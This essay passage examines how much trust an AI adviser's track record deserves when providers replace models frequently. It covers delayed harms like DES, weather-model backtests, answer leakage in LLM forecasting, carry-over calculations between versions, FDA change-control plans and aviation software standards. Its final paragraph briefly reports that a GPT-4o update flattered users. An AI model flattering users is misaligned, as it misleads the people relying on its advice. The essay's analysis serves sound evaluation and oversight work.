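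|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, retired since Claude 3 | 11 | 12 months | 14 months | 25 months |
| OpenAI, text models shutting down between December 2026 and April 2027 | 13 | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |

The lists leave out models that have no shutdown date yet, some of which may last longer. But none of these 24 snapshots stayed in service for three years, and the patients in Herbst's first study were between 15 and 22. If a provider replaced its model every 14 months, it would be on its thirteenth by the time a daughter turned 15. A cancer that appeared then would be evidence about the first model, and about the thirteenth only if the advice had stayed the same through twelve updates.

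A model's short service life can also limit how many people it harms. Doctors prescribed DES for three decades, but if a model gives bad advice that its successor doesn't repeat, only about a year's worth of users will have received it. Providers can't count on this, because a successor trained on much the same texts may give the same advice. People who already acted on the advice also remain at risk after the model is retired.

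Investigators would have trouble reconstructing what happened. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose the ability to use retired models in comparative studies, though it has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again. In 2046 it might be possible to ask a 2026 model about blood thinners, but that wouldn't show who had followed its advice. Herbst's team could ask mothers what they had taken, but the National Cancer Institute says that in most cases it may now be impossible to confirm whether a woman used DES, because doctors have retired or died and their records are hard to find. People are even less likely to remember which version of a chatbot they consulted twenty years ago.

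### Testing on the past

Developers can sometimes test a system's predictions on past events instead of waiting for future ones. They limit the system to what people knew at some earlier date, ask it about events that have happened since, and score the answers the same day. Forecasters call this backtesting.

Backtesting works well for weather forecasting. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, tested Google's WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023 to 2025. They chose the model's design using data from 2022 and, for each test year, retrained the model only on data from before that year. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI model could forecast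 just over 30 hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Google has published the model's forecasts live since June 2025, and that year they remained more accurate than the physics-based system's in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, so the backtest had not been misleading.

Researchers could test medical advice for slow harms in a similar way. They could give a system patient records from 2000, ask it to choose a drug for each patient, and look up who had broken a bone by 2020, which would cover twenty years of latency in an afternoon. Unlike a storm forecast, however, the choice of drug can change the outcome, and a patient's record shows only what happened on the drug she took. The test therefore needs many patients who took the drug the system would have chosen and who were otherwise similar to those who didn't.

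### Events without precedent

A system can do well on past events and still fail at something the past doesn't contain. Climate scientists call a rare event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record (*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*). Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such events artificially in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of the AI weather model FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another after removing nearly every tropical storm of Category 3 or above. They then tested both on 20 storms that had reached Category 5, the highest.

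The version of the weather model trained without strong storms predicted them to be much weaker than they were. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a single day in 2023, but every forecast from this version had the storm weakening at first. A third version, trained with the strong storms but without a random quarter of the data, did about as well as the full one, so the failure came from the missing strong storms rather than from having less data. All three versions scored about the same on ordinary weather, so their general record could not have shown which one would fail in a catastrophe.

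More recent results are considerably better for AI. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that many earlier tests of extreme weather compared different kinds of forecasts. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 and 42 degrees are equally likely, it should predict 39, and it will seem to have missed the record whenever the temperature reaches 42. A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together show the range of possible weather. Wessel and colleagues looked at land temperatures in 2022 that broke the local record for the month and hour. Between 39% and 45% of them were higher than every forecast in the European Centre's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2.

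Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that the advantage of AI ensembles grew for heat as records were broken by larger margins, but shrank for wind. Changing only the dataset they treated as the truth could reverse the ranking of some older models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report that the best AI model they tested located tropical cyclones better than the European ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still predicted peak winds that were too weak.

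These findings may not conflict with the experiment on strong storms. A July temperature that would be unprecedented in London is ordinary in Madrid, so a model can learn from one place about conditions that have never occurred in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model did much better there than a version trained without strong storms from any basin. "Unprecedented" therefore has to mean that nothing similar has happened anywhere the data cover.

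Slow harms can easily be missing from all existing records. Suppose that in 1955 someone had tested advice to take DES against the records of every pregnancy since 1940. The test would have found almost no sign of the cancer that DES caused in daughters exposed in the womb, because the oldest were only about 14. A backtest can reveal a slow harm only if the harm has already occurred and been recorded. Nobody has yet grown up asking AI systems for advice from early childhood, so no records show how such people fare at thirty.

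### Leaked answers

Keeping past outcomes out of a language model's training data is much harder than keeping the weather of 2023 out of a weather model's, because the language model's training text may already describe how things turned out. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers whose conference decisions were already public, and the model recognized 28. It named a first author in 27 cases, all correctly, and recognized none of 20 invented titles. Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, recognized one of the 60.

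A model that knows who wrote a paper may not know whether the conference accepted it, but it could easily have learned both from the same web page. Remembering a paper doesn't always help, though. When Opus 4.6 reviewed papers that had already been decided, it said it recognized 11 and accepted them all, while Guo would have expected it to accept about five. The conference had rejected three of the 11, and the authors had withdrawn a fourth.

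The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster tested on it in 2025 could work out that the answer was no, because the testers already had an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one published dataset were trivial for this reason. Limiting a search engine to old pages doesn't fully solve the problem. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only later.

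A small leak can greatly reduce a forecast's measured error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction *w* of the way from its value without the leak to the true outcome. If the score is the squared error, the leak removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of it. For example, if a model without the leak gives 60% to something that then happens, its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty raises it to 80% and cuts the error to 0.04, a reduction of three-quarters.

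The usual check for leaked answers in a backtest is whether a model does worse on events after the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They gave five leading models only questions that nobody could have answered until after that date, and four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. Training data are legitimately more informative about the weeks just after they end than about the following year, so scores can fall over time even without a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of scores can distinguish this decline from a leak without an outside reference, such as a second model whose training data cannot contain the answers. Using such references, they found no significant leak at the dates they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Backtests can therefore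 still be useful if they are run carefully to account for leaks.

The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before a certain year, as *DatedGPT* (2026) does. In its investment tests, giving one model later knowledge raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65. But to test for a harm that takes twenty years to appear, researchers would need a model trained on nothing written after 2006. That model would lack most of the medical knowledge a doctor needs now, and its good record would be evidence about a different system from the one that advises patients.

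Guo's preregistered tests avoid leaks altogether because the conference has not announced its decisions yet. He recorded his plans in the Bitcoin blockchain so anyone can check the date. He has to wait only about a month for the results, but someone who registered a prediction about fractures would have to wait twenty years.

### When everyone follows the same advice

Herbst's team could link the cancer to DES because most mothers had never taken it. In the 25 years before 1971, about 4.8 million American women took the drug and the country had nearly 100 million births, so roughly 95% of pregnancies were unexposed. If doctors had followed the advertisements and prescribed it in all pregnancies, the mothers of the healthy women would have taken it too, and comparing them with the patients' mothers would have shown no link. Doctors could still have compared the daughters with women born before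 1940, but much else had changed since then.

A widely used AI system could bring about what those advertisements only recommended. If it steers nearly every patient of a certain kind to the same blood thinner, few similar patients will take the alternative for comparison. Its answers vary with how people phrase their questions, and many people ignore advice, so some comparison would usually remain. But people who ignore advice differ from those who follow it in other ways that affect their health.

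Advice can also make its own track record out of date when many people follow it. Suppose a system recommends an antibiotic that cured 95% of patients with a common infection when doctors rarely used it. If doctors everywhere begin to prescribe it, resistant bacteria will spread and the drug will fail more often, even for patients who have never consulted the system. The old record was still accurate for its time, and a backtest would have confirmed it.

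### When a tradition's record expires

A long selection history can become outdated in much the same way. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that preparations for extreme weather are based on past experience, and that communities which have rarely faced severe extremes are especially vulnerable to record-breaking ones. Record-breaking heat over land now occurs several times more often than it would in a stable climate. Unprecedented heat is emerging fastest in tropical regions, where temperatures used to vary little. A village there may have built its houses and timed its planting to suit the same narrow range of weather for five hundred years. That history is good evidence about the old climate, but much weaker evidence of how the village will cope with a summer three degrees hotter than any its people remember.

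In a changing environment, an AI system that developers retrain every year may have a more relevant track record than an inherited practice. People deciding whether to move livestock before a heatwave would do better to consult an AI forecast that has tested well on recent summers than a rule from their great-grandparents' time.

Whole generations have lived on a traditional diet from childhood to old age, so harms that take twenty years to appear have had time to occur, even if people may not have recognized them, as with chronic cassava poisoning. If the diet weakened bones after two decades, some old people in the village would have fractures, and a visiting doctor could examine them today. She could not yet learn whether the blood thinner an AI system favours has the same effect, because the patients she would examine only started taking it last year.

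## How stable an adviser must be for trust to accumulate

A few years of use could not reveal the bone fractures, but other errors show up much sooner, such as a dose so high that the patient bleeds within days. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI system to choose doses of the blood thinner, learns the outcomes of 1,000 choices a week, and catches every dangerous dose. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous doses are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the hospitals would need about 30,000 outcomes without one, by the rule of three, which would take about 30 weeks.

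But the provider replaces the system every eight weeks, about as often as DeepSeek did when it released ten versions under one model name. The hospitals collect only 8,000 outcomes per version, enough for a limit of about 1 in 2,700. After ten years they would have half a million good outcomes and still not have reached their target, unless some of the evidence from one version counted towards the next.

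### How much has to carry over

The first version ends its eight weeks with 8,000 outcomes. If the second version inherits a share *c* of them, it ends with 8,000 + 8,000*c*. The third inherits the same share of that total, and so on. The total approaches

8,000/(1 − *c*)

If *c* is one half, the total approaches 16,000. For it to approach 30,000, *c* must be about 0.73.

Even that is slightly too low, because the total peaks on a version's last day and falls to 22,000 when the next version arrives. To stay above 30,000 through every update, the hospitals would need a *c* of about 0.79. With a *c* of 0.8, the total first reaches 30,000 after about 54 weeks, compared with 30 for a system that never changed.

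The carry-over needed depends heavily on how often the system changes:

| Time between updates | Outcomes per version | Carry-over needed to approach 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 weeks | 30,000 | none |
| 15 weeks | 15,000 | 0.50 |
| 8 weeks | 8,000 | 0.73 |
| 4 weeks | 4,000 | 0.87 |
| 1 week | 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 1 day | 143 | 0.995 |

All 24 dated Anthropic and OpenAI snapshots with known service lives lasted at least a year, so hospitals that adopted one on its release day could reach 30,000 without any carry-over. They would then have at least about 22 weeks to benefit from the result before the provider withdrew the model. The shorter intervals are more realistic for aliases, and for the instructions, filters and databases around a model. The last row is close to what Hatherley calls continuous updating, in which developers constantly feed new data back into a system. Almost everything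 users know about such a system comes from versions that no longer exist.

### Where the carry-over figure comes from

The formula shows how high *c* would have to be, but the hospitals still need evidence that *c* is that high. They can get some by running the new version on their old cases. If it chooses the same dose as the old version for 98% of them, the outcomes for those patients also count toward the new version's record, because the patients would have received the same dose from either version.

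It would be a mistake to set *c* at 0.98 and stop there. Nobody knows how the other 2% of patients would have fared on their new doses. If just 1 in 200 of the changed doses is dangerous, that adds 1 dangerous dose in 10,000 overall, which is the whole of what the hospitals are willing to tolerate. To rule this out with 95% confidence, they would have to check about 600 changed doses and find nothing wrong. In general, if the new version changes a share *d* of the answers, the number to check is

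30,000 × *d*

If 0.1% of the doses change, 30 checks are enough. If a fifth of them change, the hospitals need 6,000 checks, and if every dose changes they need 30,000, as they would for a new system. This is a reasonable way to make retesting proportional to the size of an update. It is slightly too lenient, because the unchanged doses may also be dangerous up to 1 time in 10,000, so the overall limit could be nearly twice the target. The method also works only if the old cases resemble future patients.

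Multiplying old evidence by a fixed share is a simplification. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference for a driverless car that moves to new surroundings. In its example, an assessor starts 80% confident in the car, and adverse scenarios are less common in the new surroundings (9%, down from 14%). After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new surroundings, she can be 84.4% confident if she ignores the old record. If she adds 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old surroundings, she can be about 89.9% confident. Further old evidence hardly helps because it can't remove her doubt about whether the two settings are alike, but new evidence continues to raise her confidence.

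A provider shouldn't be able to discard a failure by releasing a new version, even if users discount the old version's successes. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. In their flat-prior example, the assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in all if there is one. If a program fails on demand 1,000, an assessor who restarts the count requires 4,602 more demands, while one who keeps the record requires 8,229.

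### Proving that a version has not changed

The simplest way to avoid the question of carry-over is to keep using one version, but the hospitals then need to know that it is the same one. A content hash, a short string that software computes from a set of files, can help because changing even one character of the files almost certainly changes the string. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployed version by its hash and keeps old versions available. Someone who records the hash during a test can request the same version a year later.

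None of the other 15 companies examined offered anything equivalent, but Replicate's practice shows that this is technically possible. However, a hash covers only the files that went into it, so a drug database that the system consults over the internet could change without affecting the hash. Users also have to trust the host to run the version they request.

Keeping old versions running costs the host money, so it eventually withdraws them. Customers can sometimes gain time by switching hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September, 143 days later. Bedrock kept one of Cohere's models for about eleven months after Cohere retired it. But another host may use different filters or store the weights at lower precision, so customers need to do some retesting even if they keep the same model.

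### Running the old and new versions together

If the provider keeps the old version available for a while, the hospitals can run both versions on every new patient, follow the old one's advice, and record where the new one disagrees.

Comparing the old and new versions of the adviser on 1,000 new patients a week, with 2% disagreement, produces 20 changed doses a week. Collecting the 600 that need checking would take 30 weeks, as long as starting a new record. Running both versions on an archive of 30,000 past cases would produce about 600 in a day, and pharmacists who spent five minutes on each could check them in 50 hours. This works only if pharmacists can recognize a dangerous dose by looking at it, so it would miss harms that nobody can yet recognize. The comparison on new patients is still useful for checking that they resemble those in the archive, though it roughly doubles the computation.

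The hospitals could also introduce the new version in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for aircraft. Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights by then, but there might be only about a thousand test flights before an aircraft is certified. A thousand flights can't support a claim about the whole life of the fleet, but together with the engineers' other evidence, they may be enough to support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, they help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. The paper calls this bootstrapping, but unlike Roxanne with her fuel gauge, the engineers get new, independent evidence at each stage.

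The engineers' other evidence matters a great deal, because outcomes alone justify only slow expansion. With a flat prior, *t* successes in a row give a 90% chance that the next *t*/9 cases will all succeed too. A hospital that relied only on its own outcomes and wanted a 90% chance of success at every stage could make each stage only a ninth as large as all the earlier stages combined. Each update would also interrupt the expansion, because the earlier outcomes would belong to the old version.

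### Updates that preserve correct answers

Providers could make carry-over easier to justify by training new versions to keep the old one's correct answers. The hospitals would need an extremely high score on the compatibility measure that Bansal and colleagues proposed. At a score of 99%, the new version chooses badly in 1 of every 100 cases where the old one chose well. If those bad choices were dangerous, the failure rate would be a hundred times the target. High compatibility is more useful where errors are less serious and the main aim is to let users keep the habits they have learned.

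Hatherley also considers giving users an "update card" after each change, describing how the system's performance, training data and known limitations have changed. He doubts that developers could keep this up for a system that changes every other day, and he notes that the cards would give doctors more to read without explaining why a particular diagnosis had changed. Software could try to explain the difference between the old and new diagnoses, but current methods only approximate a model's reasoning, and in one study they produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

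### When a provider should disclose a change

Users can't retest in proportion to a change if they don't know that anything has changed. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or in what the system refuses to do, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
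| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to instructions, filters, search, routing, tools or computing budget | Log and disclose it within a fixed time |

The component trigger would have helped the doctor most, because it would have given her the date when the provider connected the model to a different drug database, even if the provider's own tests showed no effect. She could then have retested her cases from that date.

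Abraham and Bucknall leave open where the thresholds should be. They warn that a provider could keep its answers to the fixed prompts steady while its other answers drifted, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. Six of the nine companies in their study have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be used to restrict it, so Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who test systems in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

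A hospital that received a notice for every change might soon stop reading them. Ferrario and Hatherley would instead sort a system's performance into a few levels and have the provider tell users about changes within a level only if they could affect how much users should rely on the system. In their simple example, a system stays at the highest level as long as its accuracy is above 90%. That threshold may suit a program that sorts referrals, but the levels have to reflect what is at stake in each use. With the same threshold, a dosing system could go from one dangerous error in 10,000 to one in 20 without leaving the top level.

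### "Proven in use"

Engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows developers to argue that existing software is "proven in use". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's guidance on how much use is enough. To show with 95% confidence that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, a developer needs 30,000 demands without a failure, the same number as in the hospital example. For 99% confidence, the developer needs 46,000.

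*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets very strict conditions: the software must stay exactly the same, people must use it exactly as they intend to use it later, and they must have detected every failure. The chapter finds these conditions all but impossible to meet in most cases. It also rejects relaxing them slightly in exchange for slightly less confidence, because software can behave completely differently after a tiny change in its inputs. In the hospitals' example, *c* is zero after any update. Daniels and Tudor allow an exception if someone can justify why a change does not invalidate the earlier data.

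Daniels and Tudor think that even unchanged software often doesn't deserve the trust that such a record seems to support. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have completed 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each would be no better at revealing the fault. They also describe a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next use.

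These examples show that hours of use are a poor measure of how many different conditions a program has run under, but records can still be useful. A tester who knew about leap years would have moved the program's clock forward, and a record that covered several leap years would have revealed the fault. The hospitals should check which kinds of patients their 30,000 outcomes include, and be less confident about any kinds that are missing.

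### Plans for changing a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more permissive about updates. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer first applying to sell an AI medical device can include a plan that describes future changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the agency authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling and explains when a change still needs a new application.

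The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), details how such a plan should work. The manufacturer sets the pass mark before it makes an update, then tests the result on data it did not use in training, generally from different sites. An update that misses the pass mark falls outside the plan. The label should tell users that updates may change how the device performs. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has such a plan, it must use the version the agency originally authorized, before any changes under the plan. This guards against gradual drift, since a long series of small changes could otherwise lead to a device very different from any the agency had examined.

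Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the EU's AI Act similarly does not require a learning system to be reassessed after changes the provider planned and documented beforehand.

A plan of this kind effectively lets most of a device's reputation carry over if each update passes its tests, so its value depends on those tests. If a manufacturer tries an update on 1,000 cases and finds no dangerous error, it can rule out only a rate above about 0.3%, which is 30 times the hospitals' target. To conclude that the rate is lower, the agency needs good reasons to think this type of change is safe. That is easier to judge for a small adjustment to a program that reads one kind of scan than for a new version of a language model.

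So far, few manufacturers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan. In about three-quarters of the plans, the manufacturer described how it would notify users. Other countries may also allow these plans, since an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how to adopt them (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The rules for devices built on generative AI remain unsettled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess and monitor these devices (FDA, 2026).

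### The case against freezing

If the hospitals kept one version permanently, they would never have to estimate carry-over, but that version would gradually suit their patients less well. Hatherley gives several ways this can happen. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same information reaches the system in a different format. Richer people may move into the neighbourhood and bring different illnesses. A celebrity may announce that she has a rare disease, and many more people may then ask to be tested for it.

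The effect can easily outweigh the benefit of a long record. Suppose that a year after the freeze, 2% of patients take a drug released too late for the system to know about it, and the system gives 1 in 20 of them a dangerous dose. That is 1 dangerous dose per 1,000 patients overall, ten times the target, however good the earlier record was. The hospitals could send those patients to a doctor, but only if someone notices that the drug is new to the system.

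Freezing also preserves known faults. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, argues that assuming a constant failure rate for software makes little sense, because engineers can remove a fault once it has caused a failure. If they succeed with probability *p* after each failure, the fault will cause 1/*p* failures on average, no matter how many people use the software. Suppose the hospitals' system has a fault that harms 1 patient in 10,000. If nobody corrected it, it would harm about five patients a year for as long as the system was in use. If engineers had an even chance of correcting it after each failure, and the hospitals paused the system while they tried, it would harm about two patients in total.

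In Bishop's aviation example, repairs reduce the expected accident rate by a factor of nearly 80, even if each one takes three months. He acknowledges that early users may face more risk than later ones, and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument. The argument also depends on assumptions that suit conventional software better than AI. It assumes that repairs add no new faults, but retraining a model to correct one answer can spoil others. It also assumes that people notice failures soon enough to keep their number small. If a dose causes fractures after twenty years, everyone who took it during that time will already be at risk before the first repair begins.

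Security repairs are the hardest to postpone. A system's track record with ordinary patients is a poor guide to how it will handle an attacker, who deliberately looks for inputs that make it fail. Once someone has published a way to make the system reveal patients' records, the hospitals should install the repair at once rather than wait 30 weeks for the corrected version to build a track record. They should rely on the system less until they have retested it.

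### A fixed check around a changing system

The hospitals may be able to avoid most of this conflict by freezing only a small part of the system. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby describes safety systems with two channels. One is complex and does the main work. The other is simple enough that engineers may be able to make it perfect, and its only job is to bring the system to a safe state when the complex channel fails dangerously. The probability that the whole system fails on a given demand is then at most about

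*C* + (1 − *C*) × *A* × *B*

where *A* is the probability that the complex channel fails, *B* is the probability that the simple one has any flaw, and *C* is the probability that something defeats both at once, such as a mistake in the requirements. In the chapter's example, *A* and *B* are both 1 in 1,000 and *C* is 1 in 100,000, which gives a total of about 1.1 in 100,000.

The hospitals could use a short program as the simple channel, with a fixed list of maximum doses and forbidden combinations, and have it send anything suspicious to a pharmacist. If there is a 5% chance that this program is flawed, and a 1 in 20,000 chance that something defeats both channels, the AI system needs to be safe only 999 times in 1,000 to keep the total risk at 1 in 10,000. It takes 3,000 good outcomes to support that rate. The hospitals would have them in three weeks, five weeks before the next update.

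This works only for errors that a simple rule can catch. Such a rule would catch a dose ten times too high but miss a permitted dose of the wrong drug, and errors of that kind all belong in *C*. If they happen once in 1,000 cases, the simple channel helps very little.

### Trusting the company's process

The hospitals could trust the company's way of making versions instead of trusting any one version. A good process might remain good through any number of updates, and its record would grow with each one. But each release would then count as only one piece of evidence. If a share *b* of the company's releases were bad, the chance of seeing no bad ones in 20 would be (1 − *b*)²⁰, which equals 5% when *b* is about 14%. So after 20 good releases, the hospitals still couldn't rule out that one release in seven is bad, even though those releases took about three years and produced 160,000 good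 outcomes. To bring that limit down to 1%, they would need about 300 good releases, which would take 46 years at this pace.

The harm a bad release does depends on how quickly the hospitals notice it. If it gave a dangerous dose to 1 patient in 100, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first 300 patients, or about two days. They could then return to the old version after harming perhaps three people. A release that failed 1 time in 5,000, twice the target rate, would take 15,000 patients to detect with the same confidence, but the company would replace it after 8,000. A good process combined with close monitoring can protect patients much better against terrible releases than against slightly bad ones.

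Aviation offers the best evidence that a process can deserve trust. Bishop calculates that if airliners' critical software were only as reliable as testing can show, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually about 40 airliner accidents from all causes. Daniels and Tudor credit DO-178C, the standard for developing aircraft software, and its predecessor. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner carrying passengers was destroyed because software developed under the older standard failed to meet its requirements. They use service history here as evidence for a process, though they argue that it is weak evidence for a program. Bishop instead credits backup systems, pilots and the repair of known faults. The standards and these other safeguards have probably all helped, but we can't separate their effects using the accident figures.

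The aviation record also depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements when it pushed the aircraft's nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor therefore don't count the crashes against the programming standard, and they conclude that engineers need to write better requirements. A record of passenger safety should still include the crashes. Someone who wants to know whether an AI company's releases are safe should likewise count harm to users, even if the model did what the company trained it to do.

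Aircraft developers have worked under much the same written standard for decades, so their projects can reasonably count as products of one process. AI companies, by contrast, change their training methods as well as their models. OpenAI added a user-rating signal to its training for the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Its earlier releases were made without that signal, so their record was weak evidence about what the new process would produce.
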